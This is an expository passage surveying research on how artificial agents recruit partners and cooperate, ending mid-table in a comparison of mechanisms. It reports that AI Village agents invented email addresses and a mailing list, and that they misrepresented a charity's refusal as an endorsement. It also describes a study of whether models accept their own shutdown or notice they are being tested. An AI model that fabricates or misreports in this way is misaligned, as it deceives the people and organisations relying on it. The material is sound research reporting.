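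In a second version, the agents formed teams by walking to the same patch of a grid and stating how much of the prize they wanted. The heaviest agent's share fell sharply when it started far from a patch, because the others had time to agree without it. A recruiter's bargaining position therefore depends on who reaches the patch first as well as on what it can contribute.

These agents learned by trial and error what to offer and what to accept. But the rules of the game enforced every agreement. And because an agent that joined no team got 0, the recruiters never had to win over a forager that was sure of getting 3 without joining.

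### Learning to pay for help

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that could reward one another. In the two-player version of its Escape Room game, an agent gains 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if the other agent pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Ordinary reinforcement learners never found a cooperative solution, because pulling the lever only lowered an agent's own reward.

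The obvious remedy, letting each agent make a payment as one of its actions, worked in some runs and failed in others. A payment changes the recipient's behavior only after the recipient has learned from it, which usually takes several games. The giver pays at once, and an ordinary learner adjusts its actions according to the rewards in the same game, so it has trouble connecting the payment with the later benefit.

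Yang and colleagues' agents learn how to pay separately from how to act. They play a game in which each agent pays the others according to what those others do. All the agents then learn from their total rewards, including payments, and play again. After the second game, each agent calculates how slightly different payments would have changed what the others learned, and how that would have affected its own reward in that game. It adjusts its payments accordingly, taking their cost into account.

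Recruitment needs this kind of conditional forecast, which requires a model of how the partner learns. In one version, the giver estimates the partner's current strategy from its past actions, but the giver also has to know what the partner sees and what rewards it receives. The giver therefore needs much more than a running score for each partner, although it doesn't need to attribute beliefs to them.

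The method worked well in 20 runs. Two-player groups came close to the best possible total of 9 (10 for leaving minus 1 for pulling the lever). Three-player groups, in which two agents had to pull, came close to 8. The agents that pulled the lever received payments for doing so and almost nothing for anything else.

Yang and colleagues also tested pairs of agents in a game called Cleanup, where apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river. One agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. At several points in training, they swapped the cleaner for scripted partners, one that cleared waste and one that fired its cleaning beam but missed. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 games, the apple collector paid much more for real cleaning than for misses. After 40,000 games it paid for misses as well, probably because its regular partner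 rarely missed by then, so the collector lost the ability to tell the two apart through lack of practice.

Agents that learn to reward others can also exploit them. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it rewarded the other for cooperating while it defected. The pair's total reward was about −3, compared with −2 when two of their agents played together and learned to cooperate. The method therefore teaches an agent to influence its partner for its own gain. Whether both benefit depends partly on whether the partner can influence it in return.

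### Language-model agents that ask for help

The AI Village is a public experiment run by AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do. Language-model agents in the Village have their own computers, share a group chat and work on open-ended goals for weeks. In 2025, four agents chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

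When a library didn't answer the agents' emails about a venue, Claude Opus 4 concluded that somebody would have to phone and that it couldn't do so itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed the project's staff to ask them to call. Ten minutes later, a member of the public in the group chat offered to do it instead. The idea of asking a person seems to have been the agents' own. The same volunteer pointed out that they could book online, so they hadn't needed a caller.

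The agents also needed someone to run the event on the day. The staff had told them to find a person, but the agents chose how. Opus emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both agreed, but Sonnet found a volunteer first by posting a request on Twitter. The event drew 23 people.

In *PRIMARY HOPE*, the volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, says she answered mainly out of curiosity. She was also free that evening, didn't mind public speaking, and hoped to set a precedent of people responding kindly to harmless requests from AI agents. The agents knew none of this beforehand. Helpers select themselves in response to a public request, as they do with a Contract Net announcement, so the recruiter can succeed without knowing what they want.

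Much of the success was due to Schiavo. Sonnet emailed her the place, the time and a list of her duties within 15 minutes. But the agents then went offline, and she received the slides only 22 minutes before she was due at the park. She had decided to go anyway, because she takes her promises seriously.

In a later project, the agents had to run an experiment on human subjects. AI Village's *Research Robots* reports that they recruited 39 participants, mainly through email and Twitter, after the staff reminded them that they could use both. Sonnet had invented most of the email addresses it wrote to, and Claude Opus 4.1 invited three fellow AI agents. The agents also left out the experimental condition, so the 39 people took a survey that couldn't test anything.

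The agents were good at recruiting one another, often for pointless work. During the story project, OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look for it. All four agents then spent four days searching, even though several people told them the list had never existed. During the survey project, o3 kept a log of mostly imaginary software bugs, and GPT-5 spent almost the whole project helping with it. Both cases count as recruitment, since something o3 did led other agents to start contributing to a goal. This took no insight into the other agents, which tended to accept what they read in the chat.

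All of these agents ran on models from 2025, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Their later reticence is also hard to interpret, because they may have been following rules. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the Village has grown to 27 agents, but that they had rules against contacting strangers uninvited during a recent fundraiser.

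In July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together unprompted in the Hugging Face security incident. Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that the public evidence makes it hard to tell whether the agents valued one another's success for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### How they do on the four-part test

The Contract Net, the two groups of learners and the AI Village can all face the test applied to the trout.

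| | Calls when it needs help | Refrains when it doesn't | Prefers better partners | Carries the skill over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract Net** | Yes | If programmed to | Yes, by a programmed ranking | To new partners, but new kinds of task need new rules |
| **Bachrach and colleagues' learners** | Yes | Untested | Unclear | To new weights and an unfamiliar bot |
| **Yang and colleagues' learners** | Yes | Partly | Yes, but one lost the distinction | To scripted partners in the same game |
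| **AI Village agents** | Often | Poorly | Inconsistently | To many tasks, often with prompting |

The Contract Net does well because its programmer has already solved the difficult problem of how to judge bids. A robot that ranks bids by distance will go on doing so even if distance stops mattering. Bachrach and colleagues' agents could never show restraint in recruiting, since no agent had enough weight to win alone. A fairer test would include some games in which one agent could take the whole prize alone, to see whether it still invited others. Yang and colleagues' agents had a reason for restraint because payments reduced their own reward, and they stopped paying for actions that didn't benefit them.

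The AI Village agents show nearly the opposite pattern. They looked for callers, hosts and survey participants without training for any of these tasks, which is far more general than anything the learners did. But they asked for a phone call they could have done without, and o3 enlisted others to deal with problems that didn't exist. Asking had almost no downside for them, so they had little reason to hold back. The Village also isn't a controlled experiment with matching situations in which the agents did and didn't need help, so we can't compare how often they asked in each, as was possible in Melis's study of chimpanzees.

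### Peers, tools and manipulation

Language-model agents now often start *subagents*, which are copies of themselves or other models that take on part of a job. When a coding agent starts a subagent to search files, the subagent has no other work to give up and usually can't decline. Calling it is like using the warehouse robot that obeys every request. Bădică and colleagues relay a warning that many systems sold as groups of agents may lack real autonomy, so the number of agents in a system doesn't measure how much recruiting happens in it.

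A peer has an outside option, and whether it agrees depends on the terms. An experimenter can test whether the called agent is a peer by giving it something else worth doing and then changing the offer. Smith's computers partly meet this standard, because a manager that has already selected a computer can skip the bidding and assign the task directly, but that computer can refuse and report why.

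Perrault and Wilder placed recent language models in a simulated world where they earned credits by completing tasks, and varied whether future partners could see a model's choices. GPT 5.6 Sol gave up more for another model when future partners would see its choices. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every partner, and making its choices public had little effect. A recruiter could therefore influence GPT 5.6 Sol by offering it a good reputation, while Claude Fable 5.1 would mostly help without any offer. Perrault and Wilder caution that small changes in how they described the task could change the models' behaviour dramatically, so these results may not hold elsewhere.

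Manipulation also gets an agent to contribute, but by giving it false beliefs about what it is agreeing to. Kozobarich describes a Village project on global poverty in which agents built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. The charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated refusal. The agents recorded this as approval and exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. Eventually they told other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people. By contrast, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 appealed for donations to Doctors Without Borders, it stated that it was an AI agent, named the group that ran it and gave a link where readers could watch the campaign.

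One way to identify manipulation is to ask whether the recruit would still have agreed if it had known the facts. A guarantee passes this test because it works best when the partner fully understands it. The Heifer claim fails for any organisation it persuaded, whether or not the agents were trying to deceive. Researchers could investigate whether the agents were trying to deceive by correcting their records and seeing if they stopped making the false claim.

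Yang and colleagues' agents make real payments, but the recipients can't refuse them, and the giver chooses each payment for its effect on what the recipient learns. This is closer to retraining a partner than to making it an offer. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent recipient might accept some payments and reject others, depending on how the giver behaves. Such a recipient could turn down payments from an agent that keeps defecting, and the giver would have to offer it something better.

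## Giving weight to another's outcome

Yang and colleagues' agents rewarded a partner because the partner's work later raised their own score. An agent can also help another because the other's situation is part of what it is trying to improve, even if it never gets anything in return. A single shared signal may be enough for this, even if the helper has no idea what the other agent wants or feels.

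### A signal without an owner

Many control systems work by reducing an error, the gap between the actual state and the desired one. Suppose each warehouse robot has an assigned spot, and its error is its distance from that spot in metres. One robot is on its spot in a narrow corridor, so its error is 0 and it stays still. It blocks a second robot that is 8 metres from its own spot. Now suppose a quarter of each robot's error is added to the readings of nearby robots. The parked robot's reading rises to 2. Its controller doesn't distinguish this from its own error, so the robot starts moving as if it were out of place. The second robot gets past, and both readings are 0 once both robots are on their spots.

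Shreesha and Levin (2024), in *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, propose that cells in a developing body help each other in this way. By stress they mean a physical marker of such an error, for example a molecule whose level rises when a cell is in the wrong place. If the molecule leaks out, neighbouring cells respond to it as they would to their own. They rearrange themselves more readily, although each cell acts only to lower its own stress. Shreesha and Levin call this "cooperation without built-in altruism". *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* also describes stress signals as hard to ignore because they mimic the recipient's own.

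Shreesha and Levin tested the idea in a simulation. Each virtual embryo was a grid of black and white cells that had to form a smiling face, and a cell was stressed if it had the wrong colour for its position. Cells already in place sent out signals about stressed neighbours. A stressed cell of the needed colour then moved towards the strongest signal by swapping places with the cells in between. It couldn't swap with a cell that was in place, so it often got stuck. In embryos with stress sharing, the stuck cell passed its stress to the cells blocking it, and they opened a temporary tunnel.

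The simulation compared three populations over 1,000 generations of artificial evolution: one whose cells could move and share stress, one whose cells could move but not share stress, and one whose cells couldn't move, so only mutations changed the picture. On a 30-by-30 grid, only the sharing population formed a perfect face, by about generation 400. By the end, the immobile population scored 0.975 out of 1, while the population that moved without sharing scored 0.91 because its early gains soon levelled off. On a 50-by-50 grid, no population formed a perfect face, and sharing brought no advantage over immobility. Shreesha and Levin expect that sharing would have brought an advantage in longer runs, but they lacked the computing resources to try them.

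The simulation tests only part of the hypothesis. Its programmers wrote the rule that a cell already in place opens a tunnel, so the results show that giving way is useful, but not that a cell would give way because it couldn't tell whose stress it was sensing. The cell also stayed where it was and lost nothing by opening the tunnel, so this was coordination by the definitions used here. The parked robot does lose something by leaving its spot, and it ends up no better off than it began. It gains from the arrangement only if it sometimes needs other robots to move too.

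A leaked signal also carries very little information. Shreesha and Levin found that maps of the stress in an embryo didn't reveal which picture the cells were forming. A neighbour that picks up the signal becomes more likely to move but gets no information about what would help. Any agent that can emit the signal can make its neighbours move, whether or not it has a real problem.

### Two agents or one?

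*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, discusses cells connected by gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. An injury can cause a burst of calcium, but calcium carries no label showing which cell it came from, so once it has spread, a cell can't tell whether it or its neighbour was injured. Doctor and colleagues argue that such cells cooperate because the self that each one serves has grown, not because any of them has become less selfish. *Bioelectric networks* likewise describes a partial erasure of individual identity.

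If that is right, stress sharing may not be cooperation, since cooperation takes at least two participants. But the two robots share only a signal. Each still selects its own movements and would ignore the other again if the leak stopped. Doctor and colleagues describe a biological parallel in which cells that wrongly lose their gap junctions can return to ancient single-celled behavior and treat the rest of the body as outside environment, which shows up as cancer. A clearer sign of a merger would be a single decision process that selects both agents' actions. Whether agents share a decision process matters even when they care about each other completely, as the crate example will show.

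### How much weight is enough

An agent can also take account of a partner without any confusion about whose error is whose. It can choose whatever maximises

own reward + *w* × partner's reward,

where *w* is the weight it gives the partner. A selfish agent has a *w* of 0, and an agent with a *w* of 1 counts its partner's reward as much as its own. Any *w* above 0 is an other-regarding preference. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent faces these payoffs:

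| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + *w* |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3 + 3*w* > 5, which means *w* > 2/3. It is better against a defector if 5*w* > 1 + *w*, which means *w* > 1/4. Each threshold is the payoff an agent loses by cooperating (2 or 1) divided by the payoff its partner gains (3 or 4).

Above a weight of 2/3, cooperating is *dominant*, meaning it is better whatever the partner does. If both agents have weights that high, they no longer face a dilemma. According to *Gift Game Metatheory*, players with aligned preferences are really playing a different game, which the game theorist Ken Binmore calls the "Prisoners' Delight".

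Weights between 1/4 and 2/3 have a stranger effect. An agent with a *w* of 1/2 cooperates with a defector, because the help is cheap for the good it does, and defects against a cooperator. If it expects its partner to cooperate with probability *p*, it cooperates only when

*w* > (1 + *p*)/(4 − *p*),

which for this agent means a *p* below 2/3. Two such agents that are each sure of the other's cooperation will therefore both defect. Forecasts matter again here, but trusting a partner makes a moderately caring agent less cooperative.

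In the crate example, an agent that cares about its partner's outcome can start lifting with less confidence that the partner will lift too, but it still needs a forecast. Lifting is better than foraging if *p* > 0.8/(1 + *w*), so the threshold falls from 0.8 for a selfish agent to 0.4 for one with a *w* of 1. It doesn't fall further because lifting alone does nothing for a partner that is foraging. Suppose two agents with a *w* of 1 each put the chance of the other lifting at 0.3. Both forage, although both want the largest possible total, because each decides separately, using its own forecast. A single agent in control of both bodies would lift with both.

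### Setting concern and prediction separately

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built agents whose concern and forecasting they could adjust independently. Active inference is a framework from neuroscience that treats perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. In these experiments, however, the agents chose mostly by comparing expected payoffs. They played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, and each maximised

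(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff.

With a λ of 0.5, both payoffs count equally. Dividing λ by 1 − λ gives *w*, so this is the same formula on a different scale. An agent that thinks only about the current round should cooperate if λ > (1 + *p*)/5. That threshold rises from 0.2 (*w* = 1/4) when the other player is certain to defect to 0.4 (*w* = 2/3) when the other player is certain to cooperate.

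Albarracin and colleagues also derived a threshold for two identical agents. In each agent's model, its partner had a 0.881 chance of cooperating if the agent itself cooperated and a 0.998 chance if it defected. This makes defecting slightly more attractive and raises the break-even λ from 0.4 to 0.420. The agents also choose with some randomness, so cooperation rises smoothly with λ instead of jumping. According to the formula, the rise is steepest at λ = 0.451, where each agent cooperates two thirds of the time. In simulations where the agents didn't learn about their partners, mutual cooperation rose from 1.5% of rounds at λ = 0.3 to 28.5% at 0.4 and 82.9% at 0.5.

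Albarracin and colleagues then gave selfish agents, with a λ of 0, the ability to learn a partner's tendencies from its moves. Two of these agents almost never cooperated with each other. Two agents with the same ability and a λ of 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. All of these agents considered only the current round, so the results support the argument that forecasting doesn't supply a reason to cooperate, but only for agents that ignore the future. Against tit for tat, agents with a λ of 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when they considered one round and 95% when they considered two.

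Concern also exposed the agents to exploitation. When an agent with a λ of 0.6 met a selfish one, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it earned almost 5 points less per round. It could learn what its partner was like, but its λ was fixed and high enough to make cooperating dominant, so what it learned did not change its choice.

### Judging another's outcome by one's own experience

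Both formulas require an agent to know its partner's reward. Outside a simulation, the agent usually can't observe that reward, and a partner that reports it could exaggerate to attract help. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) avoids both problems with agents that use their own experience to judge others' outcomes.

1. The agent records what it observed, what it did, what it observed next and what reward it received.
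2. From these records it learns to predict its own reward.
3. It applies the same predictor to another agent's observations and actions, which gives an estimate of what it would have earned in the other's place.
4. It uses the estimate in a social preference, such as a bonus when others do well or a penalty for being ahead of or behind them.

Mohamed and colleagues tried this in Escape Room, the game with the lever and the door. An agent that has left through the door has learned what leaving is worth, so when it sees another agent at the open door, it assumes leaving is worth about 10 to that agent. Pulling the lever reduces an agent's own reward by 1, so with one agent at the door, pulling is worthwhile if the other agent's outcome gets any weight above 1/10. In groups of five, three had to pull so that two could leave, for a best possible total of 17. Ordinary learners again failed, while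 the best self-referenced learners reached 17.

They also used a five-agent version of the river-cleaning game. The most productive agents could see each other's true rewards and harvested 1,530 apples, but the poorest earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Self-referenced agents with an aversion to inequality harvested about 12% less, and each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate a fifth of the apples.

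Self-reference alone doesn't explain this fairness, because agents that used the same kind of estimates with a purely benevolent preference still split into cleaners and eaters. The inequality-averse agents also estimated future rewards. Without those estimates, an agent that had just cleaned the river would have looked badly off, even though apples were about to grow for it.

In a third game, seven agents had to leave some apples uneaten so that more would grow. The best self-referenced learners collected twice as much as ordinary ones, but agents that could see true rewards collected even more. The agents could also fire a beam that took 50 points from its target. The reward predictors learned mostly about this penalty, so their estimates were weakest in this game.

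During training, each agent receives the others' own observations as well as a view of their movements, which is more access than an onlooker normally has. When Mohamed and colleagues limited every agent's view to a small window, cooperation collapsed among the inequality-averse agents. These agents still estimated rewards accurately, but their estimates of future reward were misleading. Learners with a benevolent preference, which used the estimates to adjust how strongly they reinforced each action, kept cooperating.

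An agent's own experience is also a poor guide to a partner with different tastes. In another test, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Cooperation continued, but those two got about as many apples as the others, whether or not agents could see the true rewards. A partner rewarded by entirely different events would be even harder to help. If it gained by staying in the room, a self-referenced agent would still keep opening the door for it.

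The predictor only assigns numbers to events, without representing what the other agent believes or wants, so it counts as a primitive in the sense used here. Mohamed and colleagues nevertheless compare the estimate to the human ability to imagine oneself in another's situation.

### Telling concern from calculation

Programmers gave all of these learning agents a weight on others' outcomes. Language models have no such programmed weight, so researchers have to infer how much a model values another's outcome from what it does. This is difficult because a model that gives something up may value the recipient's outcome for its own sake or may expect to benefit later. Perrault and Wilder designed their experiment to separate these motives.

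In their prompt, the model is one of many instances on a platform where tasks earn credits. Every instance pays 10 credits for upkeep after each round, and the platform permanently shuts down any instance whose balance falls below zero. An instance can spend spare credits, worth about a dollar each, on whatever goals it prefers. The model then chooses between two packages that set the work or pay for both it and another model.

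| What is at stake | More generous package | Less generous package |
|---|---|---|
| **Credits** | The other gets 40 | The model gets an amount that varies |
| **The model's survival** | The other gets 10,000 and the model shuts down | The model gets 1 and survives |
| **The other's survival** | The other gets 1 and survives | The model gets 100 and the other shuts down |
| **Tasks** | The other gets more of the work that the model itself prefers | The model keeps the work it prefers |

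The choice about credits measures *w* directly. A model that is indifferent between 40 credits for the other and 20 for itself has a *w* of 1/2.

The other model was described in one of seven ways. In two, it was the model's own "continuation" or a "fork" of it, which the prompt defined identically as an instance with the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and the same context. In a third, it had the same weights but a different history, and in a fourth, both were different. In two more, it had different weights but similar goals or similar capabilities. In the last, it was a model of an unknown family that had mostly spent its spare resources on video games.

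Perrault and Wilder also varied the conditions. In the baseline, the other model wouldn't learn what the first had chosen. In the public condition, future partners could see every choice. In the repeated evaluation, they told the model in the prompt that this was part of training and that its score was its credits averaged over many runs. In that condition, a model that reasons about its copies would have good reason to cooperate with them.

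If a model becomes more generous to the same partner when its choices are public, the increase is evidence of calculation. Calculation can't easily explain why a model would treat a continuation better than a fork, since the two are equally useful to it. A model that treats them alike might value both or neither, so equal treatment doesn't establish calculation. Giving up preferred tasks is also better evidence of concern than giving credits, because the recipient can't use pleasant work to help the giver.

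GPT 5.6 Sol gave credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals the same weight as its own, and gave less weight to credits for other recipients. It usually accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 credits for a continuation, but almost never did so for a fork. It was more generous in public with credits and preferred tasks, but was no more willing to shut down or to spare its partner. In the repeated evaluation, it became much less generous even to copies, so there was no sign that it was reasoning about them. It still gave up some preferred tasks for its continuation.

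Perrault and Wilder conclude that GPT 5.6 Sol has other-regarding preferences towards instances it treats as close to itself, and is mainly calculating towards the rest. But the model was also quite willing to let its continuation shut down in return for 100 credits of its own, which complicates this conclusion. That choice would be odd if the model cared about the continuation as a separate agent, but it makes sense if the model adds the two balances together and maximises the total. The question about cells applies here too, and Perrault and Wilder accept that models may draw no strict line between themselves and others.

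GLM 5.3 also seemed to act from a mixture of concern and calculation. It put some value on keeping every kind of partner running, at about the same rate whether or not its choices were public, which suggests concern. Its treatment of less similar models seemed more calculated, because it gave them more credits and preferred tasks when future partners could see. The repeated evaluation reduced all of its cooperation.

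Claude Fable 5.1 was much more generous. In the baseline, it valued almost every partner's credits as much as its own, accepted its own shutdown for the other's benefit, refused to let the other shut down, and nearly always gave up preferred tasks. The main exception was the video-game player, whose shutdown it was more willing to accept in all three conditions. In the repeated evaluation, it began to value credits for its copies above credits for other models, and became more willing to let a copy shut down for credits. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as maximising the total for models that behave like itself, reasoning they didn't see in the other two models.

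Most of Claude Fable 5.1's generosity has been attributed to something other than calculation. Making its choices public had little effect, which suggests that it wasn't concerned about its reputation among future partners. But a model might also be generous because it expects its testers to approve, and hiding its choices from partners doesn't remove that motive. Claude Fable 5.1 mentioned that the situation might be a test or a simulation in only 4% of sampled baseline responses, compared with 19% for GLM 5.3. This doesn't show that it was unaware, because even when the prompt said outright that it was an evaluation, Claude Fable 5.1 mentioned it in only 29% of responses and GLM 5.3 in 46%.

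The models' stated reasons were also an incomplete guide to their motives. GLM 5.3's full reasoning was available, and most of its shift towards generosity in public came in responses that mentioned reputation or reciprocity. For GPT 5.6 Sol, only summaries were available, and they barely reflected several changes in its behaviour. A further experiment could put a copy's reward in conflict with the model's own. The model should keep helping if it values the copy for its own sake, but stop if it helps because copies usually share its goals.

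Perrault and Wilder's caution about framing applies even within this experiment, where replacing the word "continuation" with "fork" changed whether GPT 5.6 Sol would accept being shut down. They expect developers to train steadier dispositions into agents that have to deal with others on their own, which would make a weight measured in one setting a better guide to the weight in another.

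## Keeping partners: reciprocity, reputation, contracts and mediators

A recruited partner may take what it came for and leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses David Hume's example of this problem, in which one farmer's corn is ripe today and another's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who gets help today has no selfish reason to return it once his own harvest is in. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

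In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player whose partner cooperates gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A selfish player will keep cooperating only if something makes up that difference of 2.

### Meeting again

If two agents will meet again, an agent that defects now can lose the other's cooperation later. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. This weight can represent the agent's patience or the probability of another round.

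Suppose a partner cooperates until the agent defects once, and then defects forever. By defecting, the agent gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). All the later rounds together have a weight of δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2.

Tit for tat, which copies the partner's previous move, punishes more mildly. An agent can defect once, cooperate while its partner retaliates in the next round, and then return to mutual cooperation. It gets 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. It gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so cooperating is at least as good only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. Defecting forever against tit for tat gains nothing once δ reaches 1/2, so the single defection sets the threshold for cooperation.

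Slow reactions also raise the threshold. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) analyses a strategy that cooperates only if both players cooperated two rounds ago, and ignores the latest round. After a defection, the punishment falls on every second round, so δ² replaces δ in the first calculation and the threshold rises from 1/2 to the square root of 1/2, or about 0.71.

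These strategies all fail if both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so defecting in the round before can't cost them any future cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even with an uncertain end and a patient partner, meeting the thresholds makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who always defect still have no reason to change.

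### What an agent has to remember

To play tit for tat, an agent only needs to tell its partners apart, tell cooperation from defection, and store each partner's last move. This uses two of the three foundations that Diau proposes, individual recognition and a very crude reciprocal credence with only two possible values.

The crudeness matters when a player makes a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other from then on and average 2.5 per round instead of 3. With permanent punishment, the same accident leaves both with 1 per round. An agent can avoid this by changing its credence gradually. For example, it could keep cooperating as long as its partner has cooperated in at least 8 of the last 10 rounds.

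A cunning partner would then defect exactly twice in every ten rounds, collecting 34 points instead of 30 and leaving the agent with 24. An agent with cost–return sensitivity would also count the favours its partner hasn't returned. That count rises by two every ten rounds, and the agent can stop cooperating when it passes some limit, without needing a view about why the partner defected.

In the animal studies behind these foundations, chimpanzees and bonobos recognised former companions after decades, and chimpanzees returned grooming after several days. But Diau leaves simulations to future work, so the paper doesn't show that the three abilities together would keep artificial agents cooperating. Tit for tat has a much longer record, and it succeeded in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. That record supports recognition and a short memory, but it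 provides little evidence of what the other refinements would add.

Diau's framework also covers only small groups in which the same partners keep meeting, not large markets in which an agent may cheat a different stranger every day.

### When word gets round

Reputation can replace repeated meetings if strangers learn what an agent did to others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a donation game where, in each round, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The two then swap roles and move on to new partners. No pair ever meets twice, so a donor that pays *c* now can get *b* in the next round only from a different agent. If that agent helps only those in good standing, donating is worthwhile when δ*b* ≥ *c*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the threshold for δ is again 1/2.

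When only the donor and recipient see each act, selfish agents always defect, however patient they are. Cooperation becomes possible if everybody sees each act, or if the recipient truthfully reports it to everybody.

The message has to identify the donor and report what it did, and often has to include the recipient's standing. Suppose A refuses to help B, who is known for never helping anyone. If the message reports only the refusal, A loses its good name for withholding help from a freeloader. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes first-order reputation, which judges the act alone, from second-order reputation, which also considers whom the act was done to. First-order rules are unstable under evolution, while some second-order rules can last. A second-order rule can be as simple as a good or bad label for each agent and a table for updating it.

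The recipient already knows how the donor behaved, but the donor's future partners must believe the message, act on it and agree on what it means. If donors ignore gossip, universal defection is stable and honest reports change nothing. When Zhu and colleagues replaced their agents' gossip with a 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told that 1 meant good.

Zhu and colleagues ran their agents on eight language models. Without gossip, agents on six of the models never donated, while those on GPT-4o Mini donated 36% of the time and those on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, donation rates ranged from 60% to 100%, although some models' rates varied greatly across the five runs. The researchers also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, partly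 by checking reports against their own experience. The agents reflected in words on trust and reputation, so their success doesn't show how little reasoning agents need for a reputation system to work.

Learning to take reputation into account from reward alone is harder than following a rule about it. An agent's act changes what another agent reports about it, which changes how a stranger later behaves, and the resulting reward is mixed with the effects of many other acts. Lin and colleagues tested four existing learning methods in a donation game, and agents trained with each method ended up treating all partners the same whenever success required treating them differently.

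A fifth agent learned from public records how others responded to reputations. It used this model to calculate how a small change in its behaviour would eventually affect its reward, and it reached 99% of the score for full cooperation. Like Yang and colleagues' agents, it needed conditional forecasts but didn't have to attribute beliefs. Because the other agents already followed a norm, the experiment shows a newcomer learning to fit in but doesn't show how a norm would start.

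### Contracts and fines

A contract can work in a single round between strangers. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other a fine. As with the two-sided guarantee that recruitment needs in this game, an amount above 2 makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does, because it exceeds the most that a player can gain by defecting. If both defect, the fines cancel out. With a fine of 2.5, the payoffs are:

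| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If the contract takes effect only once both players accept it, accepting is safe. Each player compares the payoff of 3 it expects under the contract with the payoff of 1 it expects without it.

The players don't have to remember or recognise anyone, or predict what the other will do. Enforcing the contract is the difficult part, because the enforcer must find out what each player did and be able to collect the fine. If the enforcer catches only half of defections, the fine has to be above 4 to have the same effect on players who care about their average payoff.

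### Handing the choice to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that chooses on behalf of any player who delegates to it. It announces its plan in advance. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that one. These are the payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates on its own | Other defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
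| **Delegate** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate on its own** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect on its own** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates. The arrangement resembles CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with copies of itself, but neither player has to read the other's code. It also requires no payments, which helps when the players value things they can't transfer.

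Delegating means giving up control. If a player could take its decision back after learning that its partner had delegated, it could defect and collect 5. A player also gains nothing by being the only one to use the mediator, since delegating and defecting both bring 1 against a partner who stays out and defects. Two players who both stay out may therefore keep doing so.

### Comparing the mechanisms

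*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared all four mechanisms using the same language models and games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

The models played four social dilemmas: a three-player public goods game, a trust game, a traveller's dilemma, and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense. They do best together if both name 5, but undercutting leads step by step down to 2.

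In the repetition test, a model kept the same partners, was shown the last three rounds, and was told there was an 80% chance of another round. In the reputation test, partners changed every round. One version showed a model its new partner's recent games, and a fuller version added the games of that partner's former partners, and of their partners in turn. In the contract and mediation tests, every model proposed a design, and the models then voted and decided whether to use the winning design.

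A score of 0 corresponds to the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 to the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from Tewolde and colleagues' simulation of a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Reputation, partner's own history** | 0.321 | Not calculated |
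| **Reputation, fuller history** | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
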